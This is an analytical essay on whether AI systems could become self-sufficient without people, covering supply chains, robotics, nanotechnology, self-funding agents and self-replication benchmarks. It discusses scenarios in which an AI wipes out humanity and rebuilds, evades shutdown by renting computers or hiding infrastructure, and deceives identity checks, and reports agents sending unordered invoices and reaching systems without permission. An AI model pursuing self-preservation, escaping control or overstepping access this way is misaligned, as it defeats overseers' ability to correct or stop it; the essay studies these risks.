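| Hardware (7) | self-repair; self-diagnosis; manufacturing and timely replacement; spare parts and materials; robustness and security; physical protection; self-replication |
| Resources (3) | energy supply; energy efficiency; finding and processing raw materials |
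| Sensing (2) | recognising objects and events; advanced sensors |
| Learning (4) | evolutionary computing; self-supervised learning; reinforcement learning; transfer learning |
| Cooperation (5) | communications technology; communication between AIs; judgement by human ethics; judgement by AI ethics; building new ethical standards |

He then asked language models to rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 to 5 in half steps. A 1 means a solution would take months to a few years, a 2 up to a decade, a 3 a few decades, a 4 several decades to a century, and a 5 possibly more than a century. The models gave each technology four ratings, assuming in turn that people help on the spot, that people help from a distance, that AIs on Earth have no help, and that AIs in nearby space have no help. The space case also assumed that people had already solved the basic problems of building a facility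 there.

Yamakawa did this five times, once with ChatGPT 3.5 and twice each with ChatGPT 4 and Google's Gemini. In four runs, every technology became harder as people did less. With full support, the process might take several decades, and with remote support, many technologies would arrive in just under a century. On Earth without human help, two runs gave a century or more for many technologies, while the other two gave several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and the ethical abilities. In space, all four runs gave more than a century. Self-replication and obtaining raw materials were among the hardest throughout.

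The fifth run, with Gemini, reversed the order, making full human support the hardest case and space without people the easiest. Most technologies scored 2.5 in space, which would mean success within a few decades. Yamakawa, who looked for an explanation partly in conversation with Gemini, suggests that AIs in space would have plenty of sunlight, a stable environment, no regulations and little to lose if an experiment went wrong. The claim about stability is doubtful. A satellite in low orbit passes in and out of the Earth's shadow roughly every hour and a half, and its unprotected surfaces can heat and cool by more than 100 degrees each time.

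Gemini put the same cases in opposite orders on two occasions, which is the best reason not to rely on any of the ratings. The agreement between the other four runs is weaker support than it seems, because models trained on much the same text tend to repeat the same common opinions, and guessing that a task is harder without help takes no special knowledge. None of the runs involved testing a robot or examining a factory. The earliest run used a version of ChatGPT whose information stopped in September 2021, before the recent rapid progress in AI. The paper dates all five runs to July 2023, although Google did not release Gemini until that December.

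Yamakawa compiled the list with ChatGPT's help, which includes judgement by human ethics among the things necessary for survival. That item received the highest difficulty rating when no people were present, yet an AI would hardly need human ethics to keep a power station running after people had gone. Yamakawa warns readers not to put much trust in the predictions, though he adds that human forecasts often lack clear logic too.

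The list is more useful than the scores because it separates tasks that people often lump together, such as repairing a machine and keeping spare parts for it. Yamakawa also points out that the items will progress at different speeds. Research on learning methods needs only computers, so an AI could use each improvement to find the next, while hardware research has to wait for physical experiments, which better chips do not speed up. AI might therefore master the learning group quickly and still be stuck on self-repair and manufacturing, much as Lee expects.

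### Ownership, money and permits

Keeping a data centre supplied takes institutions as well as skilled workers. If a transformer fails, the operator orders another from a manufacturer, which buys steel and copper on credit. A bank moves the payment, customs officers clear the shipment, a haulier gets a permit for an oversized load, and the grid company approves the connection. If the new transformer is faulty, the operator can sue the manufacturer. The people involved don't have to care about AI, because they do their jobs in the expectation that they will be paid and that the law will enforce the contracts.

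An AI cannot legally take the owner's place in this chain, because no country's law lets an AI system own a transformer or sign a contract in its own name. A person or a company has to do it. Regulators can also slow a project even when the technology already works, as Lee's account of Waymo shows.

How necessary these institutions are depends on whether people are still alive. If everybody died, permits would no longer delay anything, because nobody would be left to refuse them. In this respect the absence of regulation would be an advantage, as Yamakawa's fifth run described it. But the suppliers would be gone too, so even a billion dollars in the bank would buy nothing.

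The AI would then need some other way to decide how many bearings, valves and chips to make, and where to send them. Millions of firms that know little about one another now coordinate this through prices and contracts. Copies of one model with the same goal might manage without contracts, since they would have no reason to cheat each other, but they would still have to find out what was needed where and plan around it. Nobody has shown whether AI can plan a whole industrial economy. The present supply system relies on money and property, but that doesn't show that no other system could work.

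Scale is a further difficulty. A factory that makes bearings or lubricants stays open because carmakers, shipping lines and thousands of other customers buy from it. An AI population that needed only a small part of the factory's output would have to run the whole plant or design a smaller one. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's conversation, raised a similar doubt about the years before AI could run industry alone. She said companies have a strong reason to automate chip factories, but may not have one to automate the production of many components further up the supply chain. If so, people would keep the dull and unprofitable jobs longest, and AI would still depend on those workers.

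Some researchers see this dependence as a way to influence AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats AI systems as lineages that reproduce, suffer failures and rely on people to restore them. If people prefer to restore systems that behave well, a well-behaved lineage is more likely to come back after a disaster. This influence lasts only while AI needs the help and people keep choosing carefully. AI can stop needing help by investing in its own means of recovery. It can also become so abundant that people's limited resources cannot cover it all.

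The paper therefore calls for institutions that can evaluate how AI behaves, direct resources to the systems that deserve them and keep some influence over which ones multiply. It warns that the chance to set them up may shrink as AI becomes more autonomous. Companies today tend to restart whatever their customers pay for, so restoring the best-behaved systems first would take a change of policy.

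People could try to keep their influence longer by delaying the technologies on Yamakawa's list. Yamakawa thinks this could prolong a period in which both sides benefit, with people supplying physical work and AI supplying knowledge that improves their lives. But he also warns that an AI that aimed to keep existing might resist the delay, which could worsen the conflict people wanted to avoid.

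## The view that the dependence on people can be removed

Governments could delay the technologies that AI would need only by holding back companies that expect to make money from them. Cotra thinks these companies will do most of the work of making AI self-sufficient just by trying to produce more at lower cost. In January 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thinks AI systems could probably go on growing for centuries if a plague killed every human in early 2036. Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within twenty years.

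Cotra's forecast assumes rapid change. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models when she wrote, couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, and she thought AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and remembering things over long periods. In a debate with Lee, she said she was optimistic about the pace because companies were trying to automate physical work at the same time as software, and because she expected AI to become much more intelligent in general.

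### The profit in automating chips and power

Cotra's main example is the chip factory. She says AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and that it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. Google designs its own accelerators but still needs a manufacturer. Collier, the moderator, points out that Americans who want to bring chipmaking back to the US keep running into a shortage of trained workers. An AI that could do those workers' jobs would be worth far more than their wages, because the industry could then open more factories.

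Lee isn't sure that people are the main limit on production. He expects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep staff on hand for when a machine goes wrong. Fixing it takes very specific knowledge, which Taiwanese engineers have and may find hard to write down. He agrees that more fabs would be profitable. The strength of the incentive to replace fab workers therefore depends on how much a lack of skilled people limits the supply of chips. If the real shortage is of machines or electricity, a company that replaced its workers would gain little beyond some saved salaries.

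Once AI has the necessary abilities, Cotra doubts that regulation, custom or physical bottlenecks would delay their use within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that the industry isn't a heavily regulated consumer industry and that its staff like new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she guesses that chip designers do the same. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could take over that part of the work. If the last abilities are still several years away, earlier AI systems will have automated much of the supply chain by then, so companies could adopt the newest ones quickly. She calls the length of the delay an open research problem.

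These reasons apply more to AI laboratories than to electricity grids and mines. Grid companies answer to regulators and keep equipment for decades. An AI company can avoid waiting for a slow grid by generating its own power, as xAI did when it installed gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, but other companies made the turbines. Taking over every supplier would mean running a large part of the world's heavy industry. Cotra's "couple of years" therefore depends on whether the slowest essential supplier will automate, or let somebody else do it.

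She wants researchers to settle some of this by mapping the whole supply chain and recording what people and machines do at each step, including how much physical work TSMC has automated. If her forecast is right, machines' share of the work should grow noticeably over the next few years.

### Whether robots lack minds or bodies

Before the debate, Lee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but that it would have too few bodies to use. Cotra replied that AI might have many bodies if it were clever enough to operate today's humanoid robots, because factories already make thousands a year. She thinks these robots are not very useful mainly because their control software is poor, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars.

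The strongest evidence against her view is about touch. Collier summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that human touch is too sophisticated for current sensors to record the signals a hand relies on. Robots therefore have no data to learn those signals from. Lee added that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, while picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Some people reply to Brooks that robots could make up for a weaker sense of touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars add radar and laser scanners to their cameras.

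Controlling a robot remotely is one way to test whether its body or its software is the limitation. If a skilled person can use the robot to repair a pump, its body is good enough for that job and only its software is lacking. If the person can't, better AI alone may not help. Cotra wants to know whether $100 million would buy a really good robot hand, and whether the obstacle is that nobody knows how to make one or that nobody would profit from it.

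Her case also depends on robots learning new work without separate training for each task. When Collier doubted that companies would bother to automate every obscure component, Cotra pointed to the history of software. Programmers first automated arithmetic, chess and some kinds of search with a special method for each. Later, developers trained models on a very broad range of text, and those models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. She expects physical work to follow this pattern. Factory machines do one job, and self-driving cars can only drive, though in a wide range of situations. A general-purpose robot could work in a mine one month and build a power plant the next, so nobody would need a separate business case for automating each component.

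Tacit knowledge, skill that workers never write down, is an obstacle for the same reason. Cotra thinks companies would train AI directly on the most valuable factory tasks. For the rest, an AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He points out that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and that an ordinary person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without anyone doing a research project first. In his view, "Future powerful AI will already be a good robotics algorithm." He expects this to come from a different kind of AI with a learning method closer to the brain's, probably in 5 to 25 years, and not from large language models.

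The human brain shows that one general learning system can master thousands of trades, but not that engineers will soon build another. Even people need practice, and many trades have no records that an AI could use to practise beforehand. A silicon wafer spends around three months in a modern fab, so a mistake in an early step may not show up for weeks. If each correction had to wait for a finished wafer, twenty corrections would take five years, however intelligent the AI was. Cotra and Byrnes's view depends on how few attempts an AI would need at an unfamiliar physical job. Cotra mentions that Google DeepMind has shown robots coping with small disturbances around them, and says she would lengthen her forecast if this technology stopped improving.

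### Filling the gaps afterwards

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would doom itself, but some of the work people do for it can wait much longer than the rest. An AI could do without a chip factory on the day people disappeared if it had good reason to think it could have one before the existing chips wore out.

In the meantime, the AI could use energy and materials that people no longer needed. Data centres use only about 2% of the world's electricity, so if every other user stopped drawing power, a given stock of fuel could in theory last fifty times as long. The real gain would be smaller because most large power stations can't run steadily at 2% of their normal output. The AI would have to keep a few of them running and isolate them from the rest of the grid.

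It could also manage with fewer chips. Suppose that half of the working chips fail every five years and nobody makes new ones.

| Share of today's chips that the AI needs | Time until only that share is left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years |
| 10% | 17 years |
| 1% | 33 years |
| 0.1% | 50 years |

Old chips fail faster than new ones, which would lower the later figures. But the AI could leave most of its chips switched off as spares, and those would age more slowly.

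The AI would need more than a large stock of chips, though. Suppose it could build a chip factory in 20 years but ran out of seals for its cooling pumps after three. It would need to learn to make seals, or find a way to do without them, within those three years. The argument therefore depends on whether the AI could restart every essential industry before its stock of that industry's products ran out. Some industries also need one another's products, so a delay in one would delay the others.

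An AI that expected people to shut it down or replace it might not wait until it was sure of all this. It could make a shutdown less likely by renting computers in many places and paying its bills, and it would then benefit if human society carried on. Renting computers this way would not protect it from a rival AI that seized every computer within reach.

Cotra notes that an AI might also avoid the gamble by getting people to build the infrastructure first, perhaps in secret. Byrnes mentions a slower version in which AI gains power first and the world then builds chips and robots for a few decades before people die out. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the world economy and include secret data centres that could survive retaliation. A project of that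 size would be hard to hide.

### Starting again from salvage

Byrnes thinks that human-level AI systems could wipe out humanity after very little preparation and then work their way back up to running the world. He finds this more plausible if enough chips already exist by then to run hundreds of millions of such systems. He expects there will be enough, because he guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person.

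In the discussion of his essay, one participant proposed a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth has died and one AI, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a chip connected to a solar panel. The AI controls two robots remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI, and they can also build more robots from scavenged parts. The participant asked what would break within weeks or months.

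The sceptic had argued that the power stations would fail, leaving the chips without electricity within two weeks at most. But the solar panel can work without the grid. Although many home solar systems switch off when the grid goes down, a resourceful electrical engineer could rewire one with car batteries and other common parts, and an AI that clever could presumably do the same. The sceptic then agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and with difficulty.

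That concession covers power, which is the easier part if Byrnes is right about the graphics card. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so a 300-watt graphics card would need four or five panels, plus batteries. The chips in an eight-accelerator server of the kind that runs today's largest models use about 8,000 watts and would need about 115 panels. Both arrangements are possible, but two robots could set up the smaller one far more quickly.

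The robots are a bigger problem. Suppose each of the two robots breaks down once a month on average, and the other takes three days to repair it. In about one repair in ten, the second robot would break down before the first was working again, and nothing would be left to fix either. On average, this would happen after about six months. The AI would have to add robots quickly or start with more than two.

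An AI system could make many attempts at once, since the world has many solar panels and only one attempt has to succeed. This would protect the system against accidents, but wouldn't help if every copy lacked the same necessary skill. The system also couldn't rely on salvage forever, because scavenged chips and motors wear out. Starting small would therefore work only if a few robots could get from salvaging parts to manufacturing them before the usable parts ran out. Nobody has shown anything like this, even on a small scale with human engineers controlling the robots.

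### Self-copying machines the size of cells

An AI might not need chip factories or humanoid robots. Cotra thinks that extremely capable AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratory experiments to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines that AI might eventually run inside machines similar to bacteria, which would multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She finds it hard to show that this route is very unlikely.

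Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case for such machines in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with algae, which can be as small as a thousandth of a millimetre across, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Like all living cells, algae contain ribosomes. A ribosome reads instructions from a molecule called messenger RNA and joins small molecules called amino acids in the order given. The chain then folds into a protein. A ribosome can follow any instructions of this kind, so nearly the same machine builds porcupines and fruit flies. Proteins can also assemble other materials, as they do when the body makes bone.

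Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that designers could do better than evolution. Evolution has to proceed by small changes, nearly all of which must be useful on their own, and it builds mostly with protein. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler explored an alternative called mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny machine would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where the designer wanted. One of Drexler's designs is a working set of gears with about 3,500 atoms, fewer than in a molecule of haemoglobin.

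An AI could build the first such machine by using ribosomes to make protein tools, then using those to make smaller, more precise tools out of stronger materials. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this could eventually lead to microscopic factories that feed on sunlight and air, double in number every hour and join together into larger structures such as power plants. At that rate, one gram of them would become a million tonnes in 40 hours if no resource ran short.

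Yudkowsky has said that an AI connected to the internet would probably find it quickest to have people build the first factories, and that it would no longer need them after that. On this view, the dependence could end within days of the first success. But he and Soares present the technology only as their best guess about what a superintelligence could work out. The takeover story in their book does not assume it, and in *Resources for Part II* they say that the story is not a prediction. An AI that took over without this technology would still need robots or people to maintain its hardware.

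The best-known critic of Drexler's idea was Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules called fullerenes. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about it. Smalley had earlier objected that mechanical fingers could not place single atoms, because the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

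Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He wrote that the known ones work in water, and that living things can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that he meant a desk-sized factory in which computers controlled conveyors and positioning arms, with no enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. He said it would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. Smalley replied that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together they will react, but usually in the wrong way, because many atoms have to move together along a particular path. He thought only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

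Drexler's version is possible only if that list includes enough reactions to make every part of the factory, because otherwise the factory could not build another. Drexler relied on calculations, and Smalley on the lack of a convincing worked example. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out his ideas in detail. That counts in his favour, but a design that nobody has refuted may still not work. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes its authors as "highly uncertain" whether anyone could make tiny self-replicating machines.

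Living cells are the only proven example of microscopic machines that copy themselves from simple materials, and nobody has designed a complete self-copying machine from scratch. Scientists have achieved parts of what Drexler describes. In 1989, physicists at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, but they used a large instrument to move the atoms one at a time. In 2016, biologists reported a bacterium that lived and multiplied with a laboratory-made set of 473 genes, but they had put those genes into an existing cell, which supplied the first ribosomes.

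If Smalley was right, an AI could still make self-copying machines that work in water, as life does, but those machines couldn't make accelerators. The AI would have to keep the chip factories going or move to a biological computer. The human brain is such a computer and runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how to load a model's weights into one.

The other dispute is about how long this would take. Yudkowsky and Soares think solving the problem mostly requires thinking, and they do not expect the testing phase to be long. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky about the need for physical trial and error, grants that AI could far outthink people but points out that digital photography took around 30 years to overtake film in cost and quality. Part of that delay was commercial, and an AI that did not need to sell products could avoid that part, but it would still have to wait for experiments.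 The supplement cites an estimate that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it could do 27 years' worth of human thinking while a cell culture grew for a day. With enough laboratories, it could run thousands of experiments at once, but 300 one-day experiments that each depended on the previous result would still take ten months.

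## Whether AI agents can obtain computers and money for themselves

An AI system can get hardware without building any, because cloud companies rent computers by the hour to almost anyone who can pay. Developers already build agents, which are models connected to software that lets them browse the web, run code and spend money for hours without a person approving each step. If an agent could earn enough to rent its own computers, it could outlast the person who started it. Several groups have tried this with real money.

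### What an agent has to secure

To keep running without an owner, an agent needs an account with a provider that continues to tolerate it, a way to pay, and chips that can hold its model.

Opening an account is difficult for an AI agent because "know your customer" and anti-money-laundering rules oblige banks to check who their customers are, and many cloud firms require a phone number or a bank card. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in transactions by AI agents, points out that these rules assume a human account holder. If an agent controls a wallet and spends from it on its own, it isn't clear who the customer is. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks to establish which legal person is responsible for an agent and who can pause it or revoke its access. An agent with no owner could not provide either piece of information.

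The chips an agent needs depend on the model it runs. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so an agent with little money would have to run a smaller model or pay a company for each request to a large one. Paying per request is simpler, but the company keeps the weights and can cut the agent off. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues mainly tested models with downloadable weights in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). If an agent that relied on OpenAI's servers copied itself, OpenAI could stop both the original and the copy by shutting those servers down.

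Even a paying agent can lose its access at any time. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog post by an agent called sami, lists five ways of earning money that failed within 40 days. One platform suspended the agent's account without giving a reason, another rejected every bid for work, and a third limited how often it could post. This is the agent's own version of events, so it is weak evidence about why each platform acted as it did.

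### The definition of a self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself going on resources it obtains and spends on its own, without needing anyone to help run it. It must work without live supervision, cover its costs without a fixed sponsor, be able to move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and change its behaviour when its surroundings change.

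They propose three mechanisms to produce these properties. The agent would sell something online and pay its bills from the income. It would use any surplus to rent more computers and start copies of itself, so that it can survive losing one. It would also monitor its results, test changes to its code and strategy, and reverse those that worsen them. Agents would reach full independence in stages.

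| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts and computers that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor switches it off |
| 2. Self-funding | Earns at least what it costs to run | The host closes its account, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Starts copies on other providers' machines | Providers close copies faster than new ones start |
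| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrites its own strategies and code as conditions change | No one company or owner can do so alone |

Level 2 begins at the break-even point:

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + computers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues call dependence on one host the "choke point" of this level. Level 3 also requires new copies to start faster than providers take old ones down.

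Their answer to the identity problem is cryptocurrency. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, with no bank involved, and some companies accept cryptocurrency for model use and computing. They conclude that strict controls by cloud firms and governments would make self-sovereign agents rarer but not impossible. That seems right for a world with many providers, some of them careless. But a wallet only lets an agent hold money. The agent still needs someone to send it money and someone to accept that money in exchange for a working machine.

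### A monthly budget

Suppose an agent runs a mid-sized open model on one rented accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. Rental prices vary by provider and chip scarcity, so the $2.50 an hour below is an assumption, as are the two smaller bills. A 30-day month has 720 hours.

| Item | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, 720 hours at $2.50 | $1,800 |
| Small server and storage for the agent's program and memory | $40 |
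| Web search, email and other paid tools | $60 |
| Payment fees, 3% of revenue | $59 |
| **Revenue needed to break even** | **$1,959** |

Failed attempts reduce income. They are not listed as a separate cost because the accelerator costs the same whether or not the work succeeds.

The agent therefore has to earn about $65 a day, or 20 paid jobs a month at $100 each. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent produced acceptable work 2.5% of the time. At that rate, the agent would have to attempt nearly 800 jobs a month to be paid for 20. Newer models probably do better, and an agent could specialise in work it is good at, such as programming.

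The agent could also switch the accelerator off between jobs. If it rented the chip for only four hours a day, it would break even at about $410 a month. This supports one of Qu and colleagues' replies to sceptics, that an agent need not be profitable all the time or at everything. They also mention MiniMax M2.5, a model whose makers report that it costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $720 a month if it runs continuously. At the same rent per accelerator, running Kimi K3 on 18 accelerators would cost $32,400 a month, although a system of that size could serve many agents at once.

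The budget also shows how hard it is to reach level 3. An agent that only breaks even can't pay for a copy. If a copy costs $2,000 for its first month, an agent that makes a profit of $200 a month needs ten months to save for one. Copies would then have to last more than ten months on average before a provider shut them down, or their number would shrink.

### What agents have earned so far

The longest careful trial is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), in which six agents, each organised around its own survival, ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The researchers gave each agent $600 and treated an empty account as death. None earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

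On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that sami, an OpenLife agent, had compiled and put on sale. It was the first money any OpenLife agent had earned outside a task that the researchers had set, and it would cover eight hours of the allowance. At one stage, most of the agents' daily budget went on being started, because the software started them every five minutes and each start cost a few cents.

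Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The agents were much worse at finding useful work than at doing work they were given. They also had almost no way to earn money online, because websites were designed for human users and the agents faced phone checks, CAPTCHA puzzles and unstable logins. People had to open the agents' accounts and repair failures. The run was not a controlled experiment, since the researchers kept improving the software, but their help should have made success more likely.

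Shorter trials lost money. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a small iPhone app for 24 hours with instructions to grow the business. It gained five users and no new revenue, and lost $447. Bottleneck Labs then gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer for 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). They earned nothing. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) puts the costs at $2,833.35 for model use and $359.80 for other spending, or about $152 per agent per day, more than twice the $65 in the budget above.

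Most of the seven spent much of their time inactive. GPT-5.6 spent $58 on advertising and attracted 48 visitors, one of whom began a $19 order but never paid. After email services blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,350 for work they had not ordered, which the organisers cancelled. Three days is too short to judge a business, since few new companies run by people would make a profit in that time. But the complaints and blocked accounts matter over longer periods too, because an agent that annoys its customers and providers loses the access it needs to earn money.

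Some agents have done better, usually because they were a novelty. According to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, about 80,000 agents are active on a platform called iLands, and each becomes dormant when its credit runs out. One of them, Pip, emailed a Cambridge philosopher on 9 September to ask for small paid jobs. The philosopher posted the email on X, and two readers gave Pip jobs worth $20 and $50. The $50 job was to describe what it is like to exist as an AI agent, which few of the other agents on iLands could also sell.

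Larger sums have been reported, but they are harder to check. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim on LinkedIn that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would make roughly $860 a month, enough to run a model that costs a dollar an hour. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own cryptocurrency wallet, which a BBC headline in 2025 called a crypto millionaire. They write that most agents of this kind depend on issuing meme coins, whose value comes from public attention. In OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자*, a developer makes the unverified claim that an agent set out to earn money after he told it that its owner had died, and that it won about $5 in online contests in 30 hours.

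### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

An agent's ability to start a copy is a separate matter from its income, and researchers have tested it much more often.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2023–2025 | 11 simplified tasks that self-replication would require | Best model under 5% in early 2023; two models over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Start a working copy, weights included, on a machine the agent had access to | 11 of 32 systems succeeded in some of ten trials |
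| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026 | Break into a vulnerable server and start a working copy there | Opus 4 6%, Opus 4.6 81%; GPT-5 0%, GPT-5.4 33% |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Spread to other devices in a simplified test | GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence; models with 30 billion parameters or fewer made mistakes when combining the steps |

The first row comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested more than 30 leading systems. The tasks are from *RepliBench*, a set of 86 that cover getting resources, obtaining model weights, starting copies and keeping them running. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well on simplified versions of the tasks that involve obtaining money and computers. They did worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access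 to it. The institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

The UK AI Security Institute tested each step separately and used simulated payment and cloud services where it could, so a score of 60% does not mean an agent would succeed 60% of the time on the real internet. In a real attempt, the agent would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would complete all four only 13% of the time.

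Pan and colleagues tested whether AI agents could copy themselves from start to finish. An attempt counted as a success only if the copied model and its agent program ran separately from the original and responded to messages. The success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 70% for one with 123 billion. The agents were copying themselves to a virtual machine on the researchers' own server, so they didn't have to pay for it or prove their identity.

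The later results in the table are higher and come from a harder task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that some copies then repeated the process against new targets. Results improved from 6% to 81% in less than a year. However, Anthropic does not publish Opus's weights, so an agent that uses Opus would need either continued access to Anthropic's servers or an open model to run on the new machine.

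Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) looks at replication on cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. It estimates that small models could match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they improve at their past rate, and that the copies might take days to double in number. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) gives the main objections, which are that the researchers simplified the experiments and that the model in control ran somewhere else. Exame's *IA pode estar a meses de se replicar em aparelhos domésticos* (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 worked on an isolated network with easier access than usual, and set up a smaller model there instead of itself. The result is therefore good evidence that a large model can organise the process, but it doesn't show whether a model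 small enough to run on the devices could.

Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that agents have also reached external systems without permission during safety tests. But there is no confirmed case of an agent leaving behind a copy that kept running.

### Identity checks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on risks from advanced AI, found in February that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. It also judged that agents could not yet work alone for long periods. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, also describes identity verification as a particular difficulty.

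The survey and the safety report are not fully independent sources. The survey's description closely matches the findings of *RepliBench*, and the safety report illustrates the same subject with the UK institute's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old models by 2026. The OpenLife trial is better recent evidence, and it shows that people still had to open the accounts in the spring of 2026.

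This barrier may remain even as models become more capable, because it depends on who is legally responsible for an account. An agent without a sponsor would have to find a provider that does not check, or deceive one that does. Governments and companies can therefore raise or lower the barrier by changing their rules. Some companies, including Google, are already lowering part of it. Google has published a standard that lets agents make payments, although a payment authorised by a known customer can still be traced to that customer.

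### Whom a self-funding agent depends on

If an agent overcame these obstacles and earned several thousand dollars a month, its developer could no longer stop it by refusing to pay. It would still need a cloud firm to keep its machine working, a bank or currency exchange to handle money that its suppliers would accept, and customers who wanted what it sold. It could replace any one of these businesses with another, but it would still depend on businesses that people run and maintain.

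The open-source project Automaton promotes agents that fund and copy themselves with no human operator, and its definition of an automaton includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." In an update on the same page, the project's creator, Sigil, reports buying more servers for the accompanying cloud service. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that their own agents also relied on budgets, platforms and human oversight to survive, and suggest that such ties might help keep an agent's behaviour compatible with human interests.

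Agents could also use money to get physical help. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a website through which agents can hire people for physical tasks. A rich agent could pay an electrician to replace a power supply in a machine it owned through a willing partner. That would free the agent from a particular data centre, but it would still depend on the electrician, who would need a society in which money could buy food.

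An agent that took over other people's devices would not need customers or a bank, so it would not have to earn income or prove its identity. It would instead depend on the devices' owners, who pay for electricity and internet access and replace devices that fail. An owner can also stop the copy running on a television box by unplugging it.

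## How long existing computers and power would last unattended

An AI agent depends on people to keep its server working, whether it rents the server, buys it or breaks into it. If all those people stopped work on the same day, nobody would deliver fuel or replace failed parts, though software could still operate equipment that a computer already controls, for example to restart a server or open a circuit breaker. Most accelerators would probably stay in working order for years, but at most sites the electricity would fail much sooner, perhaps within days. The evidence is much better for chips than for power, because engineers count chip failures but nobody has tested how long a national grid runs unattended.

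### How accelerators fail

Chips wear out even though they have no moving parts. Electric current slowly pushes metal atoms along the thinnest wires until a wire breaks, and the insulation inside the transistors can break down. The chip and the board beneath it expand and shrink by slightly different amounts as they heat and cool, which eventually cracks the solder between them. *Machines that know they are aging* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) says that long exposure to voltage also reduces the timing margins that let a processor calculate without errors. Heat speeds up most of this damage.

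Many faults do no permanent harm. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, or a controller on the chip can hang until something restarts it. Recent GPUs also make small repairs themselves, such as switching to a spare row when a row of memory cells goes bad. Staff replace a GPU if it keeps failing after the spare rows run out.

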